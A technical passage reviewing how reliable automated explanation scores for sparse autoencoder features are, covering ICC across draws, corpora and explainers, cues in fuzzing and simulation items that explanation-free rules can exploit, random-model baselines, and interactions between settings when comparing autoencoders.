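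The high ICC values probably overstate how well a score describes a feature. If the ten active texts in a test happen to be easy, every paraphrase scores higher, and the ICC counts this luck as a lasting property of the feature. This effect would show up only if the test were repeated with new texts.

The two explainers had nearly the same average scores. On Pythia, Gemini Flash averaged 0.74 for simulation and 0.64 for detection, and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.75 and 0.64. On Apertus, GPT-4o mini was slightly ahead on all four scores even with Gemini Flash as the scorer, so there is no sign of a bias in Gemini Flash toward its own explanations.

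But the highest-scoring features often differed between explainers. For Pythia, the reported lifts imply that the two top-ten lists shared four features for simulation, one for detection, three for fuzzing and six for purity. The small overlap for detection is surprising given its ICC of 0.75, and is probably due to ties. Each detection score is based on 20 yes-or-no answers, so scores move in steps of 0.05, and all 31 that the paper prints for individual features are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. If dozens of features share the top scores, the choice of ten is largely arbitrary.

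Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, and it might have scored its own wording differently from another model's. The team therefore repeated the Pythia test with paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. The ICC was 0.80 for simulation, 0.87 for detection and 0.33 for fuzzing, similar to the original results. Purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46. Rewording an explanation seems to do little harm, at least for detection and simulation.

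### Why fuzzing looked so unreliable

Fuzzing scores in the study by Van der Ben and colleagues were only slightly above the 0.50 expected from guessing. They averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 on Pythia and around 0.52 on Apertus, while the median in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues was 0.76. Van der Ben and colleagues reported AUC instead of balanced accuracy, but the two are equal when the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers, as it did here. They describe fuzzing as unreliable under every kind of change and advise against relying on it alone, but a simpler explanation for their results is that their version of the test barely worked.

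If a scorer mostly guesses, features can't differ much in their true scores, and the ICC will be low whatever the researcher changes. The prompt's lack of worked demonstrations may be part of the problem. The study is good evidence that this fuzzing test was unreliable, but it provides little evidence about a version in which the scorer performs clearly better than chance.

### Changing the corpus

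A feature's score can legitimately differ between Wikipedia and computer code. Feature 7223 on Pythia had explanations about bacteria and diseases on three corpora and about computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, and van der Ben and colleagues suggest that it responds to a broad idea of infection. Feature 3070 had the explanation "Disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia and explanations about products, services or technical material on the other corpora. Its simulation score was 0.44 on Wikipedia and 0.81 on the Pile.

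The team argues that specialised features can't explain all of the instability, since reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. This is reasonable, but changing the corpus also changed the sampled texts, so the comparison mixes the effect of subject matter with chance differences between samples. Comparing two separate samples from the Pile would have shown how much of the variation was due to chance.

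As in Paulo and colleagues' study, the corpus also limited which features the team could test. Of the 300 Pythia features sampled, 258 were active on at least one text from the Pile, 215 on at least one from Wikipedia, and 190 on at least one from each of the four corpora. Requiring features to be active on ten texts reduced the number to 143 for the Pile and 121 for all four corpora.

Van der Ben and colleagues also tested whether researchers could detect instability with less effort by checking whether explanations stayed similar. They turned each explanation into a vector and compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average similarity across corpora was 0.84 on Pythia and 0.82 on Apertus, and they concluded that explanations stay similar even when their scores differ.

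However, a similarity of 0.84 is not high on this scale. The explanations of feature 63699 on Apertus had that similarity, although they described headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub. So the explanations may have changed a great deal across corpora. An explanation can also change while the simulation score stays steady, since this feature's score stayed between 0.68 and 0.82 throughout.

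### Five draws and feature 2208

The team's most striking example is feature 2208 on Pythia. In all five draws, the explanation was about algebraic equations, usually with variable assignments, and the average similarity was 0.96. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the swings to the test texts because the explanations were nearly identical. The average scores in their appendix suggest a more specific problem.

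| Draw | Simulation, feature 2208 | Mean simulation, Pythia | Mean simulation, Apertus | Mean purity, Pythia | Mean purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

In four of the five draws, feature 2208 scored within 0.09 of the average Pythia feature, so most of its variation between draws was shared by the other features. If each feature had its own independent random selection, the random differences would nearly cancel out over 239 features. Based on the standard deviations in the same appendix, the sampling error of each Pythia mean should then be about 0.02, but the means range from −0.12 to 0.52.

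The five draws also rank in the same order on Pythia and Apertus. The simulation rankings alone would match by chance once in 120 times, and the purity rankings also match across the two models, though in a different order from simulation. Something must have affected all features in a draw alike, in both models. The program may have reset its random seed for each feature, so that draw 2, for example, took the 3rd, 18th and 40th strongest texts for every feature. This would explain the matching rankings, but the data can't confirm it.

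The scores are also strangely low. The same Pythia autoencoder averaged between 0.67 and 0.74 for simulation on the Pile with the ten strongest texts, but only 0.19 over the five draws of ten texts from the strongest 100. Explanations may predict activations less well when all the texts activate the feature to a similar degree. Many features also had fewer than ten active texts, and van der Ben and colleagues do not explain how they filled the pool of 100 for those features.

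These shared shifts affect the ICC. For draws, the team used the one-way ICC, which assumes that every deviation is independent. Liljequist and colleagues show that this version is invalid when all the scores in one round of measurement shift together. Its expected value is then roughly

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{one-way}}\approx\frac{\sigma_r^2-\sigma_c^2/m}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2-\sigma_c^2/m}$$

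where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of lasting differences between features, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of the shared shifts, $\sigma_v^2$ the remaining noise and $m$ the number of draws. A large shared shift can push the result below zero even when features do differ.

For simulation on Pythia, the published means, standard deviations and ICC imply that $\sigma_r^2$ is about 0.009, $\sigma_c^2$ about 0.057 and $\sigma_v^2$ about 0.064. Putting these into the formula gives −0.02, as reported. Liljequist and colleagues also describe an F-value that tests for shared shifts. It should be close to 1 if there are none, and here it is more than 200.

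Without the shared shift, the ICC is $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2)$, or about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. The rankings were therefore very inconsistent, but the negative values do not show that they were "less consistent than chance", as Van der Ben and colleagues describe them. The shared shift is not a problem for detection, whose Pythia means ranged only from 0.61 to 0.63, but its ICC across draws was also poor.

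### Do the settings matter more than the architecture?

The study's main claim is that four settings (corpus, draw, explainer and wording) together account for more of the variance in scores than the architecture does. Chen repeats this conclusion. The study's appendix divides the variance as shown below, in percent, with Pythia first and Apertus second. The main text gives somewhat different figures, such as 59% for draws in the Pythia simulation scores, where the appendix gives 50%.

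| Source of variance | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

These shares are hard to reconcile with the average scores. On Pythia, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across architectures and from 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora. The range is slightly wider for architectures, yet architecture is assigned 2% of the variance and the corpus 38%.

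The reason seems to be that the two percentages measure different things. The team could track how one feature's score changed across four corpora, but not across architectures, because each autoencoder learns its own features. Only differences between the averages can count for architecture, whereas every change in an individual feature's score counts for the other settings, including random noise. The statistical model the team describes has terms for the feature and several of the settings but none for leftover noise, so the noise has to end up in one of the other terms.

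If the corpus made no difference, and scores changed only because each test used a few random texts, this method would still assign a large share to the corpus. The same noise would hardly affect the architecture's share, because it would average out over 250 features.

The published figures for simulation on Pythia fit this explanation. The estimates below come from the means, standard deviations and ICCs in the paper.

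| Source | Range of means | Variance of the means | Variance within features | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.12 to 0.52 | 0.057 | 0.12 | 50% |
| Corpus | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 38% |
| Explainer | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 5% |
| Paraphrase | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.0003 | 0.014 | 4% |
| Architecture | 0.60 to 0.76 | 0.006 | Not measurable | 2% |

We get shares of 46%, 41%, 5%, 5% and 2%, close to the published ones, if we add up the variance within features for the four settings and the variance of the means for architecture. If we compare only the variance of the means, architecture accounts for more than corpus, explainer and wording combined. Draws still account for far more than architecture, but the experiment on draws is the one with the unexplained shared shifts.

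On Apertus, the standard autoencoder had about 6% of its features (roughly 4,000) active on a typical token, compared with about 160 for the other two architectures. A difference in scores between architectures could therefore come from the number of active features rather than the architecture itself.

The baseline also varied between experiments. Gemini Flash's explanations of BatchTopK features on the Pile had average simulation scores of 0.49 to 0.53 in the corpus, paraphrase and architecture experiments, but 0.67 in the explainer experiment. Each experiment used its own random sample of features, but sampling error alone would be only about 0.03. The gap is about as large as the largest difference between architectures, which was 0.17. It may be related to how many active texts the chosen features had.

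Van der Ben and colleagues also compare architectures with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. On Pythia, the largest absolute value was 0.44, between Matryoshka and standard autoencoders on simulation, and the same pair hardly differed on fuzzing. This is a fairer comparison, and they are right that the differences were mostly modest and depended on the score. They also describe all the differences on Apertus as small, but the means and standard deviations in the appendix imply a $d$ of roughly 0.7 between BatchTopK and Matryoshka on detection.

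The team calls the shares approximate and limits its claim to the configurations it tested, which used one scorer and one layer per model. The study therefore doesn't establish that settings outweigh architecture in general.

Between draws, the average simulation score on each model moved by about 0.6, while the gap between Pythia and Apertus stayed between 0.00 and 0.07. Much of a shared shift may therefore cancel out when two autoencoders in one study go through the same selection of texts. This does not protect comparisons with scores from other papers.

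### How many test texts a score needs

Part of the instability has a simple cause. If the scorer answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.65$, this is 0.11 with 20 texts and 0.03 with the 200 that Paulo and colleagues used. The true error in this study was probably smaller. Detection scores in the draw experiment had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06 across features, and that spread includes the noise, so the noise can't be larger. The formula also assumes that all 20 answers are equally uncertain, but a cautious scorer rejects almost every random inactive text and errs mainly on the active ones. If it accepts three of the ten active texts and rejects all the inactive ones, it scores 0.65, the highest detection score in the printed examples.

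Even so, small amounts of noise matter when features score so alike. If all the variation between draws came from the small number of texts, the ICC with ten times as many texts would be

$$\frac{10\,\rho}{1+9\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the original ICC. For detection, it would rise from 0.18 to 0.68 on Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.43 on Apertus. This is an optimistic estimate because the explanations also changed between draws, and more test texts would not help with that. But it suggests that much of the poor reliability could be a matter of test length.

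Simulation scores may have been affected more. Since the prompt asks for only one number per text, each score may be a correlation over a few texts. When there is no true relationship, a correlation over 20 pairs has a standard error of about 0.23, and one over ten pairs about 0.33. The simulation scores within each draw had standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.35. A simulation score based on hundreds of tokens could be much steadier.

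Other studies also use short tests. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which relates interpretability scores to how useful autoencoders are, scores each feature on 14 short passages, as *SAEBench* does. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which compares autoencoders for single tokens with those for longer chunks of text, uses four active and four inactive passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses longer tests, with up to 100 passages. The table gives the standard error for an accuracy of 0.75.

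| Study | Texts per feature | Standard error for one feature |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 8 | 0.15 |
| *SAEBench* | 14 | 0.12 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | 20 | 0.10 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 100 | 0.04 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 200 | 0.03 |

Short tests are less of a problem for averages. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* and *Beyond Token Scale* each score 1,000 features per autoencoder. With 14 texts per feature, averaging reduces the error from the small number of texts to about 0.004. A test can therefore be long enough to compare two autoencoders but far too short to choose the best ten features of either.

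However, averaging over many features doesn't remove every effect of a short test. *Beyond Token Scale* scores each feature by the harmonic mean of the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive ones rejected, which is zero if either share is zero. Suppose the scorer would accept half of all active passages and reject every inactive one. The feature would score 0.67 with unlimited passages but an average of 0.63 with four of each kind, because unlucky samples lower the harmonic mean more than lucky ones raise it. Including more features of this kind wouldn't reduce the average loss of about 0.04. The loss varies with the share of active passages accepted, so it could slightly distort a comparison between autoencoders.

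### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test whether their scores are stable before using them to compare autoencoders. To do this, they repeat the whole procedure several times, changing one setting, preferably the draw of examples. An ICC below 0.5 means the scores are unreliable, and a lift below 2 means the list of top features is close to random. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, because a stable score can still measure the wrong thing.

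For five draws on Pythia, the check took only six hours and 5,970 calls to a language model, about five per feature and draw. Pythia's detection scores would fail the ICC test, with an ICC of 0.18. They would narrowly pass the lift test, with a lift of 2.09, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.21, so that pass is weak evidence.

This test is sensible for selecting features, but it can mislead in both directions when used to compare averages. A study with noisy feature scores could fail it and still have a precise average, while a lift calculated from rankings does not reflect a shift that affects every feature equally. Publishing the average score for each draw would deal with this, and would have made the problem in the draw experiment obvious. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting two versions of the ICC when such shifts occur, one that counts them as error and one that ignores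 them.

Under the team's reporting checklist, a paper with only one draw should also list this as a limitation. The checklist leaves out the scorer, the prompt and the number of test texts per feature. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a low ICC comes from the features or from a test that was too short.

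## Audits that score without a useful explanation

Repeating a measurement under different settings can't reveal a flaw present in all of them. Suppose a scorer ignored the explanation and answered fuzzing items by counting the marked tokens. Every paraphrase of an explanation would get the same score, so a paraphrase test would show perfect reliability.

An audit looks for such flaws by removing something the score is supposed to depend on. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Chen removed the explanation. Other teams kept the explanation but partly randomized the language model or the autoencoder, which should have left less to explain.

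Chen's audit compares the scorer with explanation-free rules, which answer each item from the way the test was built. Such a rule can use the positions of tokens, the marks, and which text a token belongs to, but not the explanation or the words of the text. If $S_{\mathcal G}$ is the score of the best rule in a chosen set, Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only when

$$\text{score}(\text{real explanation})>S_{\mathcal G}\quad\text{and}\quad\text{score}(\text{shuffled explanation})\le S_{\mathcal G}$$

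where a shuffled explanation is one that belongs to a different feature. If a rule that knows nothing about the feature does as well as the scorer, the level of the score says little about the explanation. It doesn't follow that the scorer used the same trick as the rule.

### Counting the marks

Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing tests. Chen took 500 random features of a GPT-2 autoencoder, which had 1,001 stored runs in total. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly all of them. A run typically has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't. Neuronpedia kept the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the published code. The code also reproduced the stored order of the items in every run, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

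Texts that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 for texts that did. The numbers differ because the code applies a threshold only when marking activating texts, where a token needs at least 30% of that text's strongest activation. To set the number of marks for the other texts, the code averages the number of tokens with any activation across the activating texts and rounds up.

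In a made-up item, a feature has an activation of 10 on "buffer" and 2 on "zone" in the phrase "a buffer zone between the two armies". The threshold is 3, so only "buffer" gets a mark. But two tokens are active, so if the other activating texts are similar, every inactive text gets two marks, such as on "train" and "noon" in "the train leaves at noon". A scorer could then get every answer right just by accepting texts with one mark and rejecting texts with two. One stored run, for feature 24047, has this pattern, and counting marks gets all 25 items right.

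Chen's count rule accepts a text unless it has the same number of marks as the inactive texts. Over all the runs, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the stored scorers. The rule rejected every inactive text, and its only errors were the roughly 6% of activating texts with the same number of marks as the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is about $(0.94+1)/2=0.97$.

This rule requires the number of marks on the inactive texts, which the code calculates from feature activations that scorers are not given. Chen therefore tried a version that uses only the unlabelled marks in a run. It treats the largest number of marks on any text as the number for inactive texts, and accepts every text with fewer. This version scored 0.905 on the original features, but Chen had devised it after seeing the data. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, the unchanged version scored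 0.902 and the stored scorers 0.844.

The guess about the largest number was right in 875 of the original 1,001 runs. In the other 126, at least one activating text had more marks than the inactive texts, so the rule wrongly accepted every inactive text. These errors account for nearly all of the drop from 0.969. Another rule, which can be applied to a single item, accepts a text if its marks form one unbroken stretch. It scored 0.913 on the new features.

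There is less evidence for other models. On 27 stored runs for Gemma 2 2B, the count rule scored 0.981 and the scorers 0.794. Without the number of marks, the rule scored 0.837, and the 95% interval for its advantage over the scorers runs from −0.13 to 0.17.

EleutherAI's current Delphi software has a different flaw. When Chen rebuilt its items, every inactive text had a mark at the same position, but only 4% of activating texts did. Rejecting any text with a mark there gave a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

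### Cropping around the strongest activation

Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 examples to 17 tokens around the token with the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91% of the activating examples. In simulation, a rule that predicts 1 on the ninth token and 0 everywhere else had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

Chen derives a formula for this score. If the feature is active only on centre tokens, the correlation is

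$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens at the centre of a text, here 1/17, and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the activations at the centre divided by their mean. With 20 texts that peak equally strongly and five that are inactive, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the rule scores 0.89. Nothing in the formula depends on the explanation.

The crop also affects fuzzing. Activating texts nearly always have a mark on the ninth token, so accepting a text when that token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Part of this accuracy comes from the code resetting its random seed, which makes it mark the same positions on inactive texts, almost never the ninth. With truly random positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the scorers. The rule scored only 0.552 on the Gemma runs, which use 127-token texts with the peak anywhere.

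OpenAI's simulation tests on neurons have a subtler weakness. They mix strongly activating texts with random ones, so a scorer can earn credit for predicting which texts are active overall without finding the right tokens. On 400 neurons, a predictor that knew only each text's true average activation would reach a correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. A good explanation should identify the right kind of text, so this credit may be deserved, but a correlation of 0.16 over all tokens doesn't show that the scorer could locate the active ones. Chen recommends also reporting the correlation within texts.

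### What changed when the cues were gone

To test whether scorers use the marks as a cue, Chen gave each inactive text the marks of an activating text of the same length. After this change, counting marks scored 0.499 and the ninth-token rule scored 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B rated both versions of the items, and its score changed by −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Llama's score therefore did not come from counting marks, although counting marks would have beaten Llama on the original items.

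Gemma 3 27B even scored 0.028 higher without the cues, because it rejected more of the inactive texts. That result is less certain, since the software could not read the format of a quarter of the model's replies.

In a comparison by Paulo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B's autoencoder with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than the one with 16,000. When Chen rescored this comparison without the mark cues, the gap changed by only 0.004 (interval −0.007 to 0.015), so the cues are unlikely to explain it. The count rule also scored lower on the larger autoencoder, so a scorer that relied on counting would have narrowed the published gap.

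However, Chen's run did not reproduce the published gap. The larger autoencoder scored 0.025 lower with the original marks and 0.021 lower with the matched ones, and the intervals for both differences include zero. The test suggests that the marks did not distort this comparison, but it doesn't confirm which autoencoder is better.

The position cue may have influenced one scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token had no mark. Texts without the mark could be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on the same texts differed by only 4 points, which could be chance.

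For simulation, Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answer options instead of writing text. Its average score for 49 features was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets and 0.331 on new 64-token texts cut at random positions. The difference looks like an effect of the crop, but a further experiment varied length and centring separately.

| Texts | Peak at the centre | Peak at a random position |
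|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| 64 tokens | 0.380 | 0.385 |

The gap came from text length, and centring made almost no difference. A longer text has more inactive tokens that a scorer can wrongly mark as active. The scorer in the earlier simulation example, which marked 90% of active tokens and 2% of inactive ones, would get a correlation of 0.80 on 17-token texts and 0.60 on 64-token texts. So simulation scores are not comparable across texts of different lengths, even without any cue.

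It is less clear whether cues affect comparisons between explainers or features. Jev scored GPT-4o mini's explanations higher than GPT-3.5's on both sets of texts, by 0.098 on the snippets and 0.062 on the new texts, though the second difference could be chance. Its rankings of the 49 features on the two sets had a correlation of 0.73. Chen found no sign that the crop reordered the features, but the test may not have been sensitive enough. When Chen planted a position cue, scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so there was no reordering to detect.

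### Shuffled explanations as a control

Giving a scorer the wrong explanation is the most direct way to test whether it uses the explanation. Shuffling the explanations lowered Jev's score on the new texts from 0.331 to 0.013. With Llama 3.1 8B as the scorer, the score fell from 0.194 to 0.019.

The same control helps interpret older results. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, random explanations had a median fuzzing score of 0.51. They would have scored well if the scorer had relied mainly on the marks, so most of the advantage of real explanations must have come from their content, whatever cues the items contained.

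Chen's requirement that a scorer beat every explanation-free rule can therefore be too strict. A scorer with 0.84 for real explanations and 0.50 for shuffled ones would fail this requirement on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 items, where a rule that counts marks scores 0.97, even though the scorer would clearly be using the explanations. The comparison with a rule is most useful when a study reports only the score for real explanations.

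A shuffled explanation can mislead a scorer as well as leave it uninformed. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's snippets to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 with the real explanation and kept only 31% of that with a shuffled one. But a copy trained without any explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of the full score, presumably by learning where in a snippet features tend to be active and on what kinds of token. For a trained scorer, the drop after shuffling can therefore greatly overstate how much the explanation contributed. The problem is probably smaller for prompted scorers, which aren't trained on the test format.

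### Features of random language models

A scorer can also use an explanation properly when the feature is of little interest. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights, whose features can't reflect anything learned in training.

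In one version, they replaced all the weights except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. In others, they replaced the embeddings too, or used the model as it was before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results of the trained and random models largely overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues show the averages only in graphs, but they also print the AUC scores of two randomly chosen features per layer. Over five layers in the first part of the network, these scores average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the random model with its original embeddings, and 0.51 for the control. Ten features per model are too few to show whether the gap of 0.09 is real, but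 the random model clearly scored far above chance.

Many of the random network's features are simple, such as one that responds to the word "record" and scored 0.969. A random network still processes the same word consistently, which may be enough for an autoencoder to find a feature for it. In the simplest case, the input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and $D$ is the matrix that turns it into $x$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, a new mixture of the same sparse features. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even strengthen this sparse structure, but they don't establish the cause.

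The explanation "the word 'record'" is correct, so its high score is justified. But a high average score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. To tell whether it has, the team measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, this spread grew in later layers, and some widely spread features still had good explanations. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens, and those with a wider spread tended to score worse.

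One printed example suggests a fault in the scoring. A feature of the random model is active on the ending "unted" in "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". Its explanation is that the token "ol" appears in various words, often as a suffix. The letters are wrong, but the explanation scored 0.926. The scorer may have accepted any marked word ending, since random marks on inactive texts seldom fall on word endings.

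The paper's title overstates its results. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap with trained versions narrowed only as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between a trained and a random one-layer model.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model (mainly Gemma 2 2B) unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In one baseline, they kept every decoder direction close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8) but did not limit the encoder this way, which determines when each feature is active. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the activation threshold and the decoder.

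GPT-4o mini explained 200 features per autoencoder, using up to 15 of each feature's strongest examples. It then judged whether each feature was active in 50 activating and 50 random inactive texts, which amounts to a detection test. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the normal autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with a nearly random decoder (0.87 in the paper's abstract). Both figures come from a single run, so the gap could be chance. With the random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

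Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The result for the nearly random decoder is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A direction $d$ with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $d_0$ can be written as

$$d=0.8\,d_0+0.6\,u$$

where all three vectors have length 1 and training can choose $u$ freely at right angles to $d_0$. The direction can therefore have a similarity of up to about 0.6 with a real feature of the model. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such a decoder has almost no chance of closely matching a given feature, but it can still learn a great deal. More importantly, explanation scores depend on when a feature is active, and so on the encoder, which the team trained without restriction.

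A completely random autoencoder scores much lower. Paulo and colleagues tested one and got median scores of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, little better than random explanations. They apparently used a normal, trained language model. The table compares the baselines, although the studies measured their scores in different ways.

| Study | Language model | Autoencoder | Score | Score with everything trained |
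|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Random, except embeddings | Trained | 0.83 (ten features) | 0.92 (ten features) |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Encoder trained, decoder nearly random | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Encoder random, threshold and decoder trained | About 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.90 on average |
| Paulo and colleagues | Trained | Completely random | 0.55 fuzzing, 0.54 detection | 0.76 fuzzing, 0.74 detection |

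The results are compatible because scores stayed high when the researchers trained the encoder, even on a random language model, and dropped when they left the encoder random. Researchers can therefore use explanation scores to distinguish an autoencoder that has found regular patterns in its input from one that has not. The scores are much less useful for determining whether those patterns come from the language model's training or were already present in the text.

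Korznikov and colleagues' random encoder scored higher than the one Paulo and colleagues tested. About 30% of its features passed 0.7, whereas only a quarter of the random features in Paulo and colleagues' detection test scored above 0.59. The higher-scoring encoder's trained threshold may have helped by limiting each feature to its strongest and most consistent texts. The teams also used different language models, explainers and scorers, so the threshold may not be the main reason.

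## Which comparisons between autoencoders survive a change of settings

Scores from two papers are hard to compare when the papers used different settings, as with the two random encoders above. This is less of a problem within one paper. A setting that raises all scores equally does not change the difference between two autoencoders, so their ranking changes only if the setting raises one score more than the other.

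### Equal and unequal shifts

In a made-up example, a researcher scores autoencoders A and B using explanations from a weak explainer and then from a strong one. The table gives two possible outcomes for the strong explainer.

| | Weak explainer | Strong explainer, equal gains | Strong explainer, unequal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Suppose autoencoder A scores 0.03 higher than autoencoder B with a weak explainer. If a strong explainer raises both scores by 0.06, A keeps the same lead. But B would seem to lead by 0.03 if a reader compared A's score from a paper that used the weak explainer with B's score from a paper that used the strong one. If the strong explainer raises B's score by 0.11 and A's by only 0.06, B scores higher than A with the strong explainer, even within a single paper.

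With 1 and 2 for the two settings, the change in A's lead is

$$(A_2-B_2)-(A_1-B_1)=(A_2-A_1)-(B_2-B_1)$$

Statisticians call this an interaction, and measuring it requires all four scores. Testing both settings on A alone gives only $A_2-A_1$, which is not enough to tell whether the ranking would change.

Few published comparisons include all four scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does, because it swaps the roles of Qwen and Mistral, as described earlier. On Pythia-1.4B with random inactive texts, having Mistral explain instead of Qwen raised the average score of the most important features from 0.551 to 0.669 for the standard autoencoder, but only from 0.732 to 0.743 for bypass. This cut bypass's lead by more than half. On GPT-2 with harder inactive texts, bypass lost its lead. Interactions can therefore be as large as the differences researchers want to measure.

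### Settings and autoencoders on the same scale

Paulo and colleagues used the same tests to compare settings and to compare autoencoders, so we can compare the sizes of the two kinds of difference. The table gives the rise in the median score for each change. The residual stream is the running total passed from layer to layer in a language model, and the MLP, or feedforward layer, is one of the components that add to it.

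| Change | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Activation values added to the prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 examples to 40 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Top sampling to stratified sampling | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Explainer: Llama 8B to Llama 70B | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Scorer: Llama 8B to Llama 70B | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gemma autoencoder: 16,000 features to 131,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Llama autoencoder: MLP output to residual stream | 0.02 | 0.04 |
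| Gemma: 32 most active neurons to 131,000 features | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Llama: 32 most active neurons to residual-stream autoencoder | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The text corpus also matters a little. The larger Gemma autoencoder had a median detection score of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile.

The difference in score between the two sizes of Gemma autoencoder is about as large as the effect of the sampling scheme or the number of examples. If two papers differ in either of these settings or in the explainer, a gap of 0.03 between their scores is very weak evidence that the autoencoders themselves differ.

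The gap between autoencoders and neurons is much more likely to survive a change of settings, but changing several at once could still hide it. Suppose one paper used top sampling, ten examples and Llama 8B in both roles, while another used stratified sampling, 40 examples and Llama 70B. If the effects added up, the second paper's fuzzing scores would be 0.19 higher, which is more than the gap of 0.14 on Gemma. The difference would be 0.13, just under the gap, if the two suspiciously identical rows for Llama 8B came from a single run with that model in both roles.

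This evidence does not prove that changing the settings would reverse a ranking within one study. Paulo and colleagues tested sampling, prompts and the number of examples only on the autoencoder with 131,000 features. The smaller autoencoder might have gained just as much from stratified sampling, which would leave the gap of 0.03 unchanged.

Testing for a reversal would not take an unusually large experiment. Suppose fuzzing scores have a standard deviation of 0.14 across features, and a feature's scores under two settings have a correlation of 0.8. With 500 features from each autoencoder, the standard error of the interaction is then

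$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{0.14\sqrt{2(1-0.8)}}{\sqrt{500}}\approx 0.006$$

An interaction of 0.03, enough to cancel the gap between the two autoencoder sizes, would be about five standard errors from zero. The study already had this many features for the larger autoencoder, so only the repeat on the smaller one is missing.

### Autoencoders and neurons

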